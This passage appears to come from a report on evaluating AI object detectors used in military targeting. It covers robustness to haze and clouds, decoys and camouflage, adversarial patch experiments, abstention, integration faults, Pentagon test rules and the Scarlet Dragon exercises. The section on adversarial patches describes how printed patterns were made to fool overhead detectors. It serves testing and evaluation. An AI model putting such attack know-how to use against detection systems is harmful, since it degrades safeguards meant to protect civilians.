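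Their scoring would also be unsuitable for a targeting test. They treated the detector's output on the clean photograph as the ground truth, so a score of 1.0 means only that the haze did not change the detector's output. A detector that mistook an excavator for a tank in both clear air and haze would lose no points. To measure error rates, testers need to compare the detector's output with labels made by people.

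Degraded images can produce false positives as well as missed objects. In Kitware's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, the same detector reported no buses or traffic lights in the original photograph but began to report them as the simulated pixels grew larger. A curve that shows only recall would not show these false positives.

Altering an image can't simulate every condition. The toolkit can make a picture coarser but not sharper, and it can't turn an oblique photograph into an overhead one because the camera never recorded the far side of the vehicle. Testers would have needed new photographs or a rendered 3D model of the missile to find the weakness in the Air Force's recogniser.

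### Checking the simulation against real images

A detector's score in simulated haze is useful only if real haze would affect the detector in much the same way. To check this, a team could photograph the same vehicles on a clear day and a hazy day, measure the visibility on the hazy day, and add simulated haze to the clear pictures to match it. If the detector finds 70 per cent of the vehicles in the real haze and 85 per cent in the simulated haze, the simulation is too mild.

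A detector's recall would differ slightly even between two sets of real pictures taken on different hazy days, because the light and the vehicles' positions change. If recall in those two sets differs by 4 points, a 2-point difference between real and simulated haze is no evidence of a fault in the simulation. Testers should also check whether the detector misses the same vehicles in real and simulated haze, since recall can be the same even when the missed vehicles are very different.

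NRTK has not yet passed this kind of check across the conditions it covers. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (February 2026) lists the correctness of the code and the repeatability of its output as verified, and operational realism and independent validation as in progress. Under independent validation it names three conferences, apparently for presentations by the toolkit's own developers, which would be weaker evidence than replication by an outside laboratory. A comparison with real degraded images from a known sensor was due in March 2026, but it concerned people in long-range video, so good results would be little evidence that NRTK is realistic for vehicles seen from a satellite.

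Kitware acknowledges other limits. The default settings assume ordinary colour images, whereas headquarters also search infrared and radar imagery. Adding haze and then sensor noise may not reproduce their combined effect. The company calls its alterations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification or as the only evidence about a model. In a targeting program, testers could use the toolkit to find the conditions in which a detector looks weakest, then use their limited flying hours to collect real images in those conditions.

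Some evidence from everyday video suggests that simple artificial changes to images can stand in for natural ones. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested twelve types of image model on the small changes between neighbouring video frames. Models that were robust to artificial colour distortions also tended to be robust to the natural changes. None of the training techniques they tried made all twelve types more robust. Showing that simulated haze or blur predicts a detector's errors in drone footage would require a separate comparison.

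### How much degradation a detector should withstand

A program still has to decide how bad conditions can get before it stops expecting the detector to work. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using human performance as the standard. They showed altered pictures of cars to about 2,000 people and estimated how far an image could change before people began to make more mistakes. They measured the change as

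Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF is a standard measure of how much visual information the altered image keeps, with 1 meaning no loss. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as zero. For artificial frost the limit was 0.84, so a model should be as accurate on images with that much frost as on clear ones. The team used such limits for eight kinds of alteration to check 13 image classifiers, and found failures that existing methods had missed.

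This standard never requires a detector to find something no person could see, but it doesn't predict which images the detector will handle poorly. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper on overhead imagery, compared neural networks' performance with quality measures based on human vision and found that the two differed significantly. An image that an analyst considers good enough may therefore not be good enough for the detector.

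If a detector works in haze too thick for analysts to make out the vehicle, they can't check its detections by eye. A military might then limit the detector's use to conditions in which analysts can verify them, even if it still scores well in thicker haze.

### Results on corrupted aerial images

The most detailed public figures come from He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*. They trained 11 detectors on clean images from DOTA, a public collection with 15 classes including ships, planes, vehicles and tennis courts. They then altered the 937 test images in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced these alterations for everyday photographs. The score was average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the classes.

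The table gives results for two of the detectors. Each figure for an alteration is the average over its five levels.

| Test images | RoI Transformer | ReDet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| JPEG compression | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 49.2 | 63.1 |
| Motion blur | 42.6 | 48.3 |
| Snow | 26.5 | 35.3 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 14.7 | 18.1 |
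| Average of all 19 alterations | 39.9 | 45.9 |

On clean images the two detectors are less than a point apart, but in fog ReDet leads by about 14 points. Choosing between them on clean scores alone would have missed this difference. He et al. think ReDet did better because its design makes it less sensitive to which way an object points. Even ReDet kept only 60 per cent of its clean score on average, and the other ten detectors kept 52 to 55 per cent.

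Replacing the part of RoI Transformer that extracts features from the image with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of about the same size, raised the average score on altered images from 39.9 to 47.8 and lowered the score on unaltered images by about a point. A different network with seven times as many parameters gave almost the same improvement. Larger versions of the original network didn't help.

In a second benchmark the team added clouds taken from real Landsat 8 satellite images. The detectors kept 79 to 86 per cent of their scores on cloud-free images, partly because clouds leave the rest of an image untouched. This result is probably too favourable, because Landsat 8 pixels are 30 metres wide and the team added the clouds to pictures detailed enough to show cars. The clouds in the test are therefore much too small for the scene and have clear gaps between them, whereas a real cloud could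 cover the whole scene.

The "snow" in the first benchmark imitates falling flakes, so it doesn't test the problem Manson described in Ukraine, where algorithms failed to recognise objects in a snow-covered landscape. The average over 19 alterations also gives zoom blur the same weight as fog, although a surveillance drone may meet fog far more often. A military should weight the results by the conditions it expects.

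In *A comparative analysis of optical sensor artefacts*, Davidson (2024) examined camera faults in overhead imagery. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, coped better with dead pixels and uneven pixel brightness than three detectors of older types, particularly when looking for large ships. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) covers natural changes in aerial and satellite images and deliberate attacks on the models that analyse them.

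These benchmarks cover specialised detectors, so their figures don't apply to vision-language models, which take written instructions as well as images. Such a model may have been trained on far more varied images, but it can give different answers to "find missile launchers" and "find trucks carrying missiles". Testers would need to vary the wording of the instructions as well as the weather in the images, and to score the model on the same images as the detector it might replace.

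### Decoys and camouflage

An opponent can use decoys to cause false positives and camouflage to cause false negatives. Unlike haze, an opponent can also adapt to the detector. If crews notice that vehicles under one type of net survive, they will use that net more, so a test result can become outdated within weeks. An adversarial test should therefore run in rounds, with a team that plays the opponent and changes its methods after seeing each round's results.

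Testers can measure how well a detector handles decoys by giving decoys their own label in the ground truth and counting how many the detector marks as real. Suppose an area contains 20 launchers and 60 decoys. If the detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and marks 70 per cent of the decoys as real, it reports 18 launchers and 42 decoys, and its precision is 30 per cent. Analysts would see mostly decoys even if the detector rarely mistook ordinary trucks for launchers.

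Testers should show the same images to experienced analysts. If the analysts accept 65 per cent of the decoys as real, the images probably don't contain enough information to tell them from real targets, and the military needs another sensor more than a better detector. The decoys should also come from more than one maker. Otherwise, a detector trained on them may recognise one maker's paint or proportions but accept another maker's decoys as real.

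The clearest way to measure the effect of camouflage is to photograph the same vehicle in the same place with and without its cover. If the detector finds the uncovered vehicle in 90 of 100 pairs and the covered one in 45, the cover has halved recall. Repeating the test from different distances shows how much closer a drone would have to fly to restore the original recall. Testers also need pictures of nets with nothing military beneath them, because developers may respond to poor results by training on netted launchers, and the detector may then mark nets over crops as launchers.

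Air Force Times reports that Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". His remark is consistent with the concern that camouflage makes such targeting less effective, but it is a manufacturer's judgement and includes no measured success rate for camouflaged targets.

### An outdoor experiment with printed patterns

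Researchers have also studied adversarial patches, which are computer-generated patterns that make a model misread an image. The easiest way to test a patch is to insert it into an image file, but an opponent in the field would have to print it, and it would have to work despite dust, glare and camera movement.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from the research organisation RAND, used four versions of a common detector. One, which had only general training, failed on overhead images even without a patch. The table shows how the other three performed when the team digitally added the larger of its two patterns. As a control, it also added a random pattern of the same size.

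| Detector's overhead training images | Measure | No pattern | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Average precision | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | Recall | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Aircraft | Average precision | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| | Recall | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Low-flying drone | Average precision | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| | Recall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Testers need the control because any large square hides part of the picture. For the detector trained on aircraft images, a random pattern alone lowered average precision from 0.45 to 0.27. The results for the drone-trained detector show why testers should measure both average precision and recall. Its average precision fell sharply but its recall hardly changed, so the pattern mainly produced false boxes and left most of the real vehicles detected. An analyst who saw so many false boxes would at least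 know that something was wrong.

The team then printed patterns and took them to a property in the Californian desert. A drone filmed a Jeep in 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up, with patterns on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. The researchers found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patterns did produce false boxes, so the printing can't fully explain the failure. The team suspects the change in scale was the main cause. In a digital check, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect. The digital attacks had also used unrealistic sizes. On the satellite images, even the smaller pattern would have been 48 metres across on the ground, while the largest printed one was 1.2 metres.

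Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. Their experiment cannot support that conclusion. It used one vehicle, one site and one method of attack, and the team judged some of the results by eye. The detectors were also weak. The satellite-trained one scored 0.05 on a data set where the winner of a public competition had scored 0.28. Even if all 22 sequences had contained a pattern and counted as independent trials, a true attack success rate of up to 13 per cent would still be plausible. Some sequences had no pattern, so the limit is higher.

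Their paper's more lasting point is that a printed pattern matters to a military only if it works better than a cheap alternative, such as a plain sheet over the vehicle. A test program should therefore test the sheet too. It should also avoid giving deliberate attacks too much weight, since Gu and colleagues found that 99.9 per cent of the failures in their ordinary videos fell outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

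### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A detector can only label an object as one of its classes or ignore it. If it was trained to detect tanks and trucks, it may label a new type of rocket launcher as a truck with high confidence. Developers can add a separate check that estimates how unfamiliar an image is and withholds the answer when the estimate is too high, which is known as abstention.

The simplest check withholds detections with low confidence scores. It would have done little for the Air Force's recogniser, which was usually wrong and highly confident. Another method measures how far a new image lies from the training images, using embeddings:

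*u*(*x*) = min over *i* of ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*ᵢ)‖

Here *z*(*x*) is the embedding of the new image, *z*(*x*ᵢ) is that of training image *i*, and the system abstains if *u* is above a chosen limit. A third method runs several separately trained detectors and withholds the answer when they disagree. This method fails if all the detectors have learned the same mistake. These checks work on a single image or box, whereas the statistical tests for data shift compare whole batches.

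Testers run the check on a set of familiar images and a set of unfamiliar ones, and report the share of each that it flags. The result depends largely on which unfamiliar images they choose. It is easy to tell a tank from a holiday photograph, but it may be almost impossible to tell an ordinary T-72 from one with new armour. The test should use images of objects that the military could plausibly encounter but that the developers left out of training.

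It should also measure what abstention does to the error rate. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections in a new area, of which 200 are wrong. The check withholds 250 of them:

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Withheld | 120 | 130 | 52% |
| Shown to the analyst | 680 | 70 | 9% |

The error rate among the detections shown has fallen by more than half. Withholding 250 detections at random would have left it at about 20 per cent, so the check does detect errors. But 70 wrong detections still reach the analyst, who may trust them more because they have passed a check. The 120 correct detections that the system withheld may include launchers, so somebody has to look at the withheld detections too. Testers should report both the error rate and the share of detections withheld, separately for each condition, because a check can keep the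 error rate low in snow by withholding nearly everything and leaving people to do the work.

Abstention also creates a display problem. Areas where the detector found nothing and areas where it abstained can look identical on a map, because neither has any boxes. If planners use the detector to look for civilians around a target, they could assume a courtyard is empty when the detector abstained there. The display needs a separate mark for areas the detector did not assess, and testers should check that analysts understand it.

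### What saliency maps reveal about background

A detector can also be right for a reason that won't hold elsewhere, such as recognising the earth walls around a launcher instead of the launcher. Testers can look for this with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. The CDAO's test software includes the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which Kitware presents as a way to explore and monitor how such models behave.

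One common method covers part of the image and measures how much the score falls:

influence of region *R* = score for the whole image − score with *R* covered

Suppose a detector gives a launcher a score of 0.90. Covering the launcher in the image lowers the score to 0.75, and covering only the earth walls lowers it to 0.25. The detector depends more on the walls than on the launcher in this image, so it may well mark an empty site as occupied.

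He and colleagues used a related kind of map, made from the network's internal signals, to examine the effect of clouds. The signal weakened over objects beneath the cloud and strengthened over the cloudy background, which fits their observation that the network missed objects and drew boxes where there were none.

A saliency map can't show whether a label is correct, because it may highlight an excavator that the detector has mislabelled as a tank. It also can't show which feature of a region mattered, such as its shape, colour or shadow. If the launcher and the walls are each enough to produce the label, covering either one may barely change the score, and the map will make both look unimportant. A photograph with a grey square over part of it is also an unfamiliar input, so the square itself may cause some of the change in score. Developers often most want to understand why a detector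 missed a launcher, but a missed launcher has no box to explain.

A few maps also don't show how common a problem is, especially if someone picked them for a briefing. Testers can measure the background's influence directly by changing it. They could photograph the same launchers at their usual sites and on unfamiliar ground, then photograph the usual sites without launchers. If the detector marks a launcher in 90 per cent of the photographs of launchers at their usual sites, 50 per cent of those on unfamiliar ground and 30 per cent of those of empty sites, it depends heavily on the background, and testers can report its error rates.

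## Testing the model inside the targeting system

A detector that works well in haze and ignores decoys can still fail once engineers install it in a targeting system. There it receives video compressed for a radio link, and it may run on a much smaller computer than the laboratory's. Other software then turns its bounding boxes into tracks, coordinates and entries in a target file. Each step can lose a correct detection or give it the wrong location, so testers have to measure the whole system as well as the model.

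### Faults between the camera and the map

| Stage | Typical fault | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Video compression | Small vehicles blur into the background | Recall on the received video, compared with the original recording |
| Onboard hardware | A reduced version of the model gives different answers, or a hot processor skips frames | Disagreements between the two versions on the same images; frames processed per second |
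| Tracking | Two vehicles swap labels as they pass each other | Label swaps per hour of video |
| Conversion to coordinates | The box is right but the position is tens of metres off | Radius that contains 90 per cent of the position errors |
| Matching to databases | The software links the detection to an old or neighbouring record | Share of detections linked to the correct record |
| Display threshold | The map hides detections that the model test counted | Precision and recall of what appears on the screen |
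| Delay | The vehicle has moved by the time its box appears | Time from exposure to display, including the slowest 5 per cent |

Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second. If a drone's link carries 3 megabits per second, the encoder has to shrink the video by a factor of 500, partly by sending a full picture only occasionally and encoding the changes in between. This compression can erase a tank that is only a few pixels wide. If the encoder sends a full picture every two seconds, one lost packet can also spoil up to 60 frames. Testers can record the video at both ends of the link and run the detector on each recording.

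Running the detector on the drone avoids the compressed link, but the drone's processor is small. To make the model fit, engineers often store its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, so each number can take only 256 values. The rounding changes the confidence scores slightly and pushes some of them across the threshold. Suppose testers run the original and the reduced model on the same 1,000 military vehicles. Both models find 880 of them, only the original finds another 30, only the reduced model finds another 10, and both miss the remaining 80. Recall falls only from 91 to 89 per cent, but the reduced model may be useless for its main task if most of the 30 lost vehicles are launchers.

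The software that prepares images for the model can do more damage than the rounding. If it shrinks a frame 3,840 pixels wide to the 640 pixels that the detector accepts, a tank 23 pixels long shrinks to about four, with no crash or error message to reveal the problem. Cutting the frame into tiles keeps the tank at full size, but a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs at least 24 tiles, so a processor that handled 30 frames a second may process only one or two.

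Tracking software links the boxes in successive frames so that analysts see one moving vehicle instead of hundreds of separate detections. Its errors build up over time. If the tracker keeps the labels right in 95 per cent of the encounters between two vehicles, a launcher that passes five trucks will still have its own label only 77 per cent of the time. After a swap, one of the trucks has the launcher's label and history, but the box on the screen stays steady, so the analyst has no reason to doubt the label.

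To convert a pixel to a position on the ground, software combines the drone's location with the direction of the camera. A small error in the angle becomes a large one on the ground when the camera looks sideways:

ground error ≈ *h* × *δ* / cos²*θ*

Here *h* is the drone's height, *θ* is the camera's angle from straight down and *δ* is the error in that angle, in radians. From 3,000 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the estimated position by about 5 metres if the camera points straight down and by 21 metres if it points 60 degrees away. At 60 degrees, a terrain map that is 10 metres too high or too low adds another 17 metres. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second and the software pairs a frame with a drone position half a second old, that adds another 25 metres. Testers can measure these errors by filming markers at surveyed points. They should report the direction of the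 errors as well as their size, because engineers can correct a constant offset but not random scatter.

The system then compares the detection with its existing records. If two sensors report positions 20 metres apart for the same launcher, the map may show two launchers. The target file may also show two confirmations if one detection arrives through two feeds. Testers can plant outdated records, such as a vehicle that has left or a building whose use has changed, and count how many the system flags.

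Changing the threshold on the map can mean that a good test result no longer applies, even if the model stays the same. If the program approved the detector in the earlier launcher example at a threshold of 0.5, and an administrator later sets the map to 0.8 to reduce clutter, the staff see 70 of the district's 100 launchers instead of the 90 they expected from the test report. When several suppliers' models feed the same map, a threshold that suits one model may also hide most of another's correct detections.

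A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, so a late detection can show it far from where it is. Average delay is a poor guide to this error because it can hide the longest delays. If 95 detections in 100 arrive after 5 seconds and the rest take four minutes because the link dropped, the average is only about 17 seconds. The map should show when the camera recorded the vehicle. If it shows when the detection arrived, a position four minutes old looks current.

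### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the tanks in a test, a classifier names 90 per cent correctly, the software places 95 per cent within the permitted distance, and the tracker links 95 per cent to the right track. If the errors at each stage are independent, the share of tanks that get through all four is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.73

No stage scored below 90 per cent, but the staff would have a complete and correct record for only 73 tanks in 100.

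Independence is usually a false assumption because the same conditions cause errors at several stages. A tank in haze is harder to detect, and it is also harder to name and follow. Suppose that half the tanks were in clear air and half in haze, and that the errors were independent within each group:

| Conditions | Detection | Class | Location | Track | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
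| Haze | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The overall share of tanks with a correct record is slightly higher than 0.73, since several errors now fall on the same tank. But a commander who relies on the system in haze gets a correct record for barely half the tanks. With these four averages, the overall share could range from 0.70, if no tank has more than one error, to 0.90, if the errors overlap as much as possible.

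Even this range is too optimistic if each stage receives worse input in the system than it did in its own test. Testers may have scored the classifier on boxes that people drew carefully, whereas the detector's boxes sometimes cut off a tank's turret. If poor boxes lower the classifier's score to 0.80, the location step's to 0.90 and the tracker's to 0.85, only 55 per cent of the tanks get through every stage. But later stages can also repair earlier errors, as when a tracker carries a box through a few frames in which the detector missed the tank. Component scores don't show the net effect, so testers have to run the whole system and score its final output.

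### Scoring the system from end to end

The chain above covers only real tanks. An excavator that the detector labels "tank" can have perfect coordinates and an unbroken track, so good location and tracking software makes the mistake more convincing. An end-to-end test therefore also needs civilian objects at known positions. Suppose testers set out 40 tanks and 60 excavators without telling the staff where they are. 28 tanks reach the target file with the right label, position and time, and so do 6 excavators labelled as tanks. The system has delivered 70 per cent of the tanks, and 18 per cent of its 34 entries are civilian machines.

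To find out where the errors arose, testers need to record every stage's inputs and outputs with synchronised clocks. They can then replay the test and replace one stage's output with the correct answer. If correct bounding boxes raise the end-to-end result from 55 to 70 per cent, improving the boxes could recover up to 15 percentage points. Testers can easily repeat this on thousands of recorded scenes, but they can't use it to test what happens when an operator turns the camera for a second look, because the recording contains only the original view.

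### What the manual and the guidebook require

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding, unlike the CDAO's test frameworks, which are only guidance. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled systems. Live fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Testers must evaluate the model both alone and inside the system. The manual lists optional checks for the model alone and mandatory checks for the integrated model. The mandatory checks include running the model on the planned hardware, considering how compression or conversion has affected it, and evaluating the consequences of possible errors. If a system contains several models, the test plan has to consider each one and their combined results.

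The manual's rules on test data are among its most useful. Developers may see an ordinary test set, but operational testers must also hold back an independent set that shares no images with the others. This held-back set must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and include conditions absent from the training data. Program managers must give testers enough access to the training data to check for leakage.

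Testers must also define the conditions in which the system will operate and gather evidence across all of them. To account for adversaries, the live fire tests must include attempts to corrupt the data and evade the model. For each test, testers must record unexpected results, the versions of the data and models, and which data were synthetic. An investigator could use this record to check whether the model in a failed test was the one the military later fielded.

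The manual sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test images. Its examples of safety problems include harm to users, equipment and other systems but not to civilians, although a tester could examine civilian harm under the heading of consequences. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language model that handles text in the Maven Smart System and probably would not cover a vision-language model.

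The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring performance at the level of the component, the subsystem, the complete system and the mission. Its main technical argument is that average performance describes these systems poorly, because small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. For example, a detector's recall might be 90 per cent at a camera angle of 30 degrees, 88 per cent at 45 and 86 per cent at 60. With an ordinary sensor, testers might assume about 87 per cent at 52 degrees, but glare from wet roads could cut the detector's recall at that angle to 40 per cent.

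Testing at evenly spaced points can miss such a drop, so the guidebook also recommends searching for the worst case, using each result to choose the next test. Automated search tools need a simulated environment that the military has approved for the purpose, and testers need to check the results against real images, as they do with simulated haze. Testers may be unable to repeat a failure exactly, because two flights over the same tank never produce identical pixels. The failure is easier to study if they save the images that reached the model as well as a description of the weather.

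Both documents are probably still current. The Pentagon's official list, *DoD Manuals & Publications*, included the manual without changes in November 2025. In July 2026, an issuance from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, still directed testers of other systems to the manual's parent instruction. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no replacement for that instruction or for the guidebook, but this is weak evidence because the log is incomplete and omits the manual. The developmental test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, described the methods and tools as "still emerging" in May 2026.

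The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies for weapon systems to require repeated testing and continuing input from users. In a separate review, GAO found that the office responsible for the manual has lost many of its civilian staff.

### Retesting after updates

Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the Maven Smart System, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the developers used the soldiers' comments in the next version. At times, several companies supplied competing vision algorithms. A system with six components that each change every 90 days would change about 24 times a year. Running a full live test of every change would require a test about every two weeks, which no headquarters could sustain.

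A more practical scheme would replay stored scenes through the whole system after every change and reserve live tests for large changes. Testers can compare the old and new versions object by object, as with the reduced model for the drone. If the new version finds 50 vehicles that the old one missed but misses 30 that the old one found, recall has improved, but testers still need to examine those 30. They also need to replace the stored scenes from time to time, as with any test set.

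Under the Department of Defense manual, the program manager decides in advance which events will trigger a new operational test. The test strategy must also list the measures that testers will repeat when the program adds a sensor or a data feed. A change outside the model can be as damaging as a change to the model itself. For example, if a network administrator halves the video data rate to save capacity, the detector's recall may fall sharply even though the model is the same. A trigger tied only to new model versions would miss this. The manual leaves the choice of triggers to each program, so a program could comply with very loose ones.

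Maven's managers hired MORSE Corporation to run continuous tests alongside the 90-day cycle. Probasco reports the arrangement but not its results, so outsiders can't tell how often an update made the system worse.

### Monitoring after fielding

The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and support for alerts and for returning to an earlier version. It doesn't specify what to count, but one simple measure is the share of boxes that analysts reject. If they normally reject 20 per cent and review 500 boxes a week, the weekly figure will usually vary by chance between about 16 and 24 per cent, so a rise to 30 per cent is worth investigating. The measure works only if analysts examine the boxes properly, because if they accept nearly everything, the rejection rate will stay low however often the detector is wrong.

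Rejections also can't be used to estimate how many targets the detector misses. For that, analysts would have to search randomly chosen images without the detector's boxes, then compare their findings with the detector's. This takes time from current operations and finds few rare targets, but 50 launchers collected this way over several months would be enough to reveal a fall in recall from 90 to 60 per cent.

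Returning to an earlier version of the model needs its own test. The old model may not accept images from a camera installed after it was removed, and if staff discover this during an operation, they may have no working detector.

Some programs haven't settled who, if anyone, will do this monitoring. GAO asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent more than 300. Still, a program that waits until fielding to decide may find that its system doesn't record the data needed for monitoring.

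### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The best-documented public case of testing Maven as a whole system is Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of the platform. According to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, the series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2021* (2021) dates the start to September and Nextgov's *One Army corps sees data education as the foundation of AI-enabled targeting* (2021) to November, possibly because they treat different events as the first.

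In the first live exercise, late that year, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open on the corps' own base. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing the target digitally took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. The exercise was an easy test of identification, since the tank had no cover and the Army had put it there. But it revealed a delay that would make the system useless against anything that moves.

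The corps quickly enlarged the exercises. The Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, reports that the third exercise, in June 2021, doubled the number of units. In the fourth, that October, software searched satellite imagery of four eastern states for specific simulated targets. C4ISRNET (2021) reports an area of 7,200 km, presumably square kilometres, and nearly 20 platforms and units from the other services. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) describes a plan for F-35 aircraft to drop two live bombs on range targets that the AI tool selected. Bad weather made live bombing unsafe, so the attacks were virtual instead.

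Later exercises tested more of the connections between organisations. In the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*, an airman explains that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon Oasis found targets with the software and passed them to Air Force controllers, who directed aircraft to strike them. NATO members took part in a 2023 exercise, and the corps had completed at least 10 rounds by August 2024. The series now runs three times a year. In round 26-1, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while it received targeting data, which tested the link to the weapon well but added little evidence about the detector.

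The published results mostly concern time and staff. A colonel told reporters in October 2021 that the aim was to use AI "to shorten the kill chain", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. By then, the time to move data from sensor to weapon had fallen by nearly half, according to the Potomac Officers Club. In 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill said that passing a target digitally took under one minute. These figures may measure different intervals. It is unclear from either account whether the figure includes the time people spent checking the identification, so the minute may cover only the transfer of an already approved target.

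Probasco reports that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of the more than 2,000 in the cell used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She based the report on interviews and on watching one exercise, and does not give the number of targets or the share that each cell got right. The 20 also don't appear to include the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but a hundredfold saving is probably too high as a general estimate.

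None of these accounts gives an error rate for civilian objects. The October 2021 search was an unusually good opportunity to measure one, because almost any box labelled "missile launcher" outside a military base in those four states would have been false. At the earlier example's rate of 0.02 false boxes per square kilometre, 7,200 square kilometres would have produced 144. The corps may have counted them. Probasco considered details of the system inappropriate to publish because American forces were using it in operations. It is reasonable to withhold a list of what the detector misses, since an opponent could exploit it, but there is less reason to withhold how often the detector marks civilian trucks.

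### Rare errors and what a live exercise can reveal

A live exercise has few targets because each one needs a range, a crew and often a weapon. If the system finds all of 10 targets, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. An error that affects 1 object in 1,000 has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing among 20 objects. Finding every target in ten such exercises would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to about 3 per cent, but only if the system stayed the same throughout. With a new version every 90 days, the early exercises would have tested software that has since been replaced.

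Safety rules also keep live exercises from testing the situation that matters most for civilians, in which a false detection could lead to a strike on them. Range staff clear people from the area before anyone drops a live bomb, and the crews know that an attack is due on a particular range. A false detection in a village 50 kilometres away can't turn into a strike, so the exercise doesn't show whether the later steps would have stopped it. Testers could study this with virtual strikes, as long as they let staff nominate the wrong object and don't correct them immediately.

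Defenders of the exercises value them for other reasons. Probasco argues that regular exercises quickly show whether developers' changes work in simulated operations, and that soldiers and software improve together. Major Adam Schinder, an Army observer, thought frequent exercises let the corps solve small problems one at a time and with less stress. This is a strong argument for using exercises to find integration faults, such as two computers being unable to exchange coordinates, which tests on labelled images would not reveal. These faults often affect a large share of attempts, and one that spoils half of all target passes has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five passes.

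Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. A controlled test might have found the weather problem earlier, but it wouldn't have shown that soldiers would notice and act. Their experience gives less reason to think they would catch errors that nobody can see on the screen, such as a launcher the model hasn't boxed or a fuel tanker that looks convincingly like a launcher.

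The corps could test for more of these errors without firing more weapons. It could place fuel tankers and farm machinery among the targets, keep their positions from the staff and log every box the system draws as well as every hit. Between exercises, testers could replay thousands of recorded scenes through the same version of the system. Testers could then use the few live targets to check the replay. If the system found 9 of 10 live targets but only half of similar targets in the replay, testers would know that the recordings or the replay equipment did not represent the real system well enough.

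## How a human-machine team trial is designed and scored

A human-machine team trial compares the decisions people make with a model to those they make without it. Testers can run one in an office on recorded imagery. An exercise such as Scarlet Dragon can show how fast a headquarters passes a detection to a weapon, but testers would have to repeat it with the detector switched off to learn whether the analysts would have done better without it.

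### Three arms on the same scenes

A sound trial tests analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts with the model. Suppose these identify 80, 88 and 84 per cent of the objects correctly. If the testers had not tested the model alone, they would see that it raised the analysts' accuracy by four points, but they would miss that the analysts had turned some of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

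Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, name the three possible outcomes: complementarity when the team is the most accurate, impairment when the person alone is, and automation when the AI alone is. Targeting staff must still judge whether a correctly labelled tank is a lawful target, so the term "automation" is not advice to leave the decision to the AI.

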